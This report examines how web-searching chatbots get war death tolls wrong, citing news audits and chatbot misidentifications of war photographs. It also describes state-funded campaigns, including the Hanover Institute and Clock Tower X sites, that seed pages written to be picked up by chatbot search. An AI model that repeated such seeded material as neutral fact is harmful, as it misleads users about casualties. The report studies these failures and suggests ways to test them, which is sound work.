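If a chatbot searches before answering, it turns the question into search queries, so the user's wording can affect what it finds. In the audit of answers about Iran, Gazzetta asked about each topic once in the Iranian government's vocabulary and once in the opposition's. Every model's answers shifted towards the side whose words the prompt used. For almost every model, the shift was larger when all of them used the same keyword-driven search index, because government vocabulary brought up pages written in that vocabulary. Similarly, for the strikes on the Omid hospital in Kabul, searches for "hospital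 massacre" and "strikes on military sites in Kabul" could bring up different tolls for the same night.

The chatbot then picks pages from the results. Most articles about an attack appear in the first few days, so it may pick reports of 400 dead over the UN's verified count from May. The selection also changes from one search to the next. When Gazzetta ran each prompt twice with the models' own search tools, the websites cited in the two runs overlapped by only 13–31%. Two people who ask the same question could therefore get different tolls, each with a link to a real page.

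Next, the chatbot has to reconcile figures with different dates and definitions. The UN counted 143 dead in March and reported 391 casualties in May. A chatbot could wrongly combine these into "the UN has raised its toll from 143 to 391". The 391 casualties include the injured, and the UN's count of the dead had risen only to 269.

The last step is attributing the figure to the right source. If a news agency quotes the Taliban government's claim of 400 dead and the chatbot writes "400 people died, according to the agency", the number and the link are right, but a reader would mistake one side's claim for the agency's own finding.

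### Audits of news answers

The largest published check by journalists that includes a death toll is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%, and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

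Those are rates for news in general. The death-toll question that the study discusses was about the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, not a war. It was among the questions the assistants handled worst: 47% of about 90 answers had significant problems, not counting poor sourcing. The figure was 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The 47% also includes faults such as missing context, so the share of answers with a wrong number may be lower.

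Several assistants cited an early US Geological Survey figure of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths from the earthquake. This was a forecast, and the survey's model gave that range a probability of only 35%. Perplexity told the Italian broadcaster Rai that the figures lacked official confirmation, but not that they were an estimate made just after the earthquake. A chatbot could easily make a similar mistake about a war by presenting an estimate of excess deaths as a count of bodies.

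The study singles out only one question about a military attack, "Why did the US bomb Yemen?". Of the answers to it, 46% had significant problems other than sourcing, but the question is about the reasons for the bombing, not deaths.

The assistants also mixed up old and new information. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that gave the date of his death. Evaluators at the Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that the assistants often combined articles from different dates, which is especially risky when a death toll is still changing. The assistants refused to answer only 17 (0.5%) of the 3,113 questions, which included extra ones that some broadcasters added.

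The products in this study are now old. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, and Gemini was running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The products were already improving. In the BBC's part of the research, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37% about six months later.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested newer models, including ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), on false claims and fake content already circulating online. Its analysis, published in August 2026, listed 39 major errors over five months. The items about wars concern pictures and video, not death tolls. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrongly identified as genuine a fake image in which Iranians formed a human chain at a power plant, and Grok and ChatGPT said a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv.

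Full Fact found 39 errors but does not say how many answers it checked, so the error rate is unknown. The charity also chose subjects on which people were already spreading falsehoods, and questions about those are probably harder than average.

A larger audit, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, covers 12,542 answers from four chatbots, including some on foreign affairs. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and reports factual errors in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. That figure does not indicate the error rate for answers about wars.

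Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results of a separate project that asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. These results cover 22 questions, mostly on British public life. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current. Asking about death tolls every day would show how long a chatbot keeps giving a first-day figure after monitors have revised it.

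No published study seems to have compared casualty figures from chatbots that can search the web with monitors' records across a set of attacks. The closest evidence on war deaths is the audit by Makhortykh and colleagues, but only two of its 28 questions asked for a toll. Researchers could test this properly by asking chatbots repeatedly about each of a set of strikes that Airwars has investigated, and saving the pages the chatbots cite. They could then score the number, its date, its definition and its attribution separately to find out which step failed.

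They could also give the chatbot the monitors' records directly. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes research in which leading models did poorly at fact-checking even with web search, but much better when the researchers supplied carefully chosen evidence. That may not hold for death tolls, because good sources can disagree about them.

### Documented errors about particular attacks

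The best-documented chatbot errors from the wars of 2025 and 2026 are about images of victims. Some of the answers could lead a user to think that reported deaths never happened, though none of these cases includes a wrong death toll.

*Risks of AI's confidently wrong 'facts'* (McClure, March 2026) describes how chatbots misidentified a real photograph taken after the Minab school strike. It showed workers digging graves for more than 100 girls in the town's cemetery. Gemini and Grok both said the picture was not from Iran, and Grok placed it in Jakarta in July 2021, during burials of people who had died of Covid. Some of the sources the chatbots offered did not contain the image, and others did not exist.

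Grok also wrongly linked footage of the Minab strike to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. The German broadcaster DW confirmed that the footage was authentic. It cited two tolls for the strike, around 150 from a UN report and at least 165 from Iranian state media, but could not verify either.

Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro told Full Fact that a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral was real. Full Fact noted that the strike itself reportedly happened and that the Iranian authorities had put the toll at 168. A chatbot's mistake about an image is therefore not necessarily evidence about the toll.

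Grok made similar errors about photographs of hunger in Gaza, which can cause indirect deaths. When a user asked what year two photographs of a malnourished child were from, Grok answered 2016. According to AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, a journalist had taken them in Gaza in July 2025. In August 2025, *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) reported that Grok had placed another Gaza photograph in Iraq in 2014. In both cases, people on social media repeated Grok's answer as proof that the pictures were not from Gaza.

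FactFinderAI, a specialised bot meant to reinforce Israeli messaging, gave the clearest denial of deaths. It denied that attackers had murdered an Israeli family on 7 October 2023, according to a Haaretz investigation reported by Dawn.

Some of the models later gave Full Fact the right answer to questions they had got wrong, but Grok still called the picture of the human chain real after Full Fact had written about it. It is unclear whether Grok ever corrected its answers about Minab and Gaza.

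Cases like these show that chatbots can make errors, but they don't show how often, because people report striking mistakes and rarely report correct answers. Grok may appear so often partly because it replies in public on X, where anyone can see its mistakes, while most ChatGPT conversations are private. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (DFRLab, 2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the June 2025 war and found that Grok was inconsistent at checking facts, particularly at recognising AI-generated images and video. This is much broader evidence than a single screenshot, but it doesn't measure how accurate Grok's death tolls are.

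### The Hanover Institute

Because chatbots with search depend on what is online, governments have a reason to publish pages for them to find. On 14 August 2026, Politico reported on US filings about the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a new think tank with more than 100 anonymous articles about Israel and the Palestinians. According to Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026), the advertising agency Piro created the institute as part of its work for Havas Media. Havas, a French company, handles most of Israel's foreign influence work in the United States. The filings describe a $100,000 campaign to inform the American public.

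Many of the headlines are questions someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Does Hamas Account for Deaths Caused by Hamas Itself?". The articles cite real sources but don't link to them, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*.

Piro's agreement does not explicitly mention influencing AI, as Common Dreams points out. Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the aim was to publish accurate, sourced facts and counter misinformation about Israel. But a month earlier he had advertised Piro's ability to shape chatbot answers, according to Responsible Statecraft (2026). The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* also found that Hanover's site contained a standard file from Res, a company that helps businesses get chatbots to cite them. Res's founder had registered as a subcontractor on the project.

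Havas and Hanover did not answer Politico's questions. Hanover has since defended its unsigned articles, saying "Accountability for the material is not anonymous" (Gizmodo, *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*).

One of the articles, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Was the Gaza Campaign Unrestrained Against an Undefended Population?* (2026), is largely about casualty counts. It cites the Gaza health ministry's figure of 71,667 deaths by 30 January 2026 and an Israeli military estimate of about 70,000, rather than inventing a low toll. It also says most of the dead were civilians, citing press reports of an Israeli military database that put the share at 83%.

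Even so, a chatbot could give a misleading answer from the article by leaving out the dates. The article compares the household survey's 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025 with the ministry's 67,075 for 3 October 2025, nine months later. Hanover states both dates and warns that they differ. Without them, the survey's estimate looks about 12% higher than the ministry's figure. The ministry's figure for January 2025 was about 49,000, so the survey's estimate was about 53% higher over the same period.

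The article's opening could also mislead a chatbot, because it gives Israel's classification of the dead from the 2014 Gaza war (44% militants, 36% civilians and 20% unclassified). If a chatbot used the 36% for the current war, it would understate the civilian share by more than half compared with the 83% that the article cites. The article also discusses aid deliveries and antisemitic comments online, so a chatbot that summarised it in reply to a question about deaths could change the subject without misquoting anything.

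### Other campaigns, and whether answers changed

Israel also has a much larger contract with Clock Tower X, the firm of former Trump campaign adviser Brad Parscale. Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts it at $46.5 million. Unlike Piro's agreement, it openly refers to "GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The firm has set up at least 11 websites with material on Israel and the war in Iran, according to Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*. Each carries a notice that Clock Tower X runs it on behalf of Israel.

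In a test reported by Euronews (2025), some chatbot answers also cited narratives from Storm-1516 and the Pravda network, two Russian operations that create false news sites. The researchers asked whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, a claim based on a fabricated news report and AI-generated audio.

NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, later tested chatbots and search engines with 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

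These are the published results on whether such material gets into answers:

| Material | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanover Institute | Piro, according to Novara Media | ChatGPT and other models drew on its articles |
| Hanover Institute | Novara Media | ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not use it as a source |
| Hanover Institute | Jerusalem Post, according to Novara Media | Perplexity relied heavily on it for a question about the Israeli army's morality |
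| Clock Tower X | Drop Site | Disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis said the campaign was working |
| Storm-1516 and Pravda | Study reported by Euronews | Six chatbots repeated the Moldovan claim as fact, several with links to Pravda sites |
| Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives | Huo | Chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines |

Accounts differ on who ran the first test. Madhyamam's *Israel-linked campaign reportedly targets AI narratives on Gaza* credits Politico, which would make the test more independent than one run by the agency that built the site. Reporters for Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in language from one of Clock Tower X's sites, and the answer cited none of the firm's sites. Parscale's team told Axios that it was seeing success but did not provide data.

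The Russian case is the strongest evidence that a fabricated claim reached chatbot answers, but it comes from 2025. The test reported by Huo suggests that chatbots had become fairly good at rejecting known falsehoods by August 2026, although AI summaries above search results did worse. That test's result may depend heavily on the claims chosen. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated ten false news claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. Rejecting a false story is also a different task from noticing that two accurate tolls cover different dates.

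When Gazzetta gave seven models the same search index, 31–33% of each model's citations went to outlets funded by governments other than Iran's, including BBC Persian and Radio Farda. Sources linked to Iran made up less than 16%. Government funding alone doesn't make a source unreliable. A death toll from any of these outlets needs the same checks on who counted the dead and when.

None of these results shows that a campaign changed a chatbot's casualty figure. A chatbot that cites a page might have given the same answer without it. Calcalist describes influence through search, but material can also influence a model without being cited if a developer later includes it in training data. Researchers could test the search route by asking a chatbot for the toll and the civilian share in Gaza with a fixed set of pages, then asking again with Hanover's article added. They could do the same with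 pages from Russian or Iranian state media and tolls from Ukraine or Iran.
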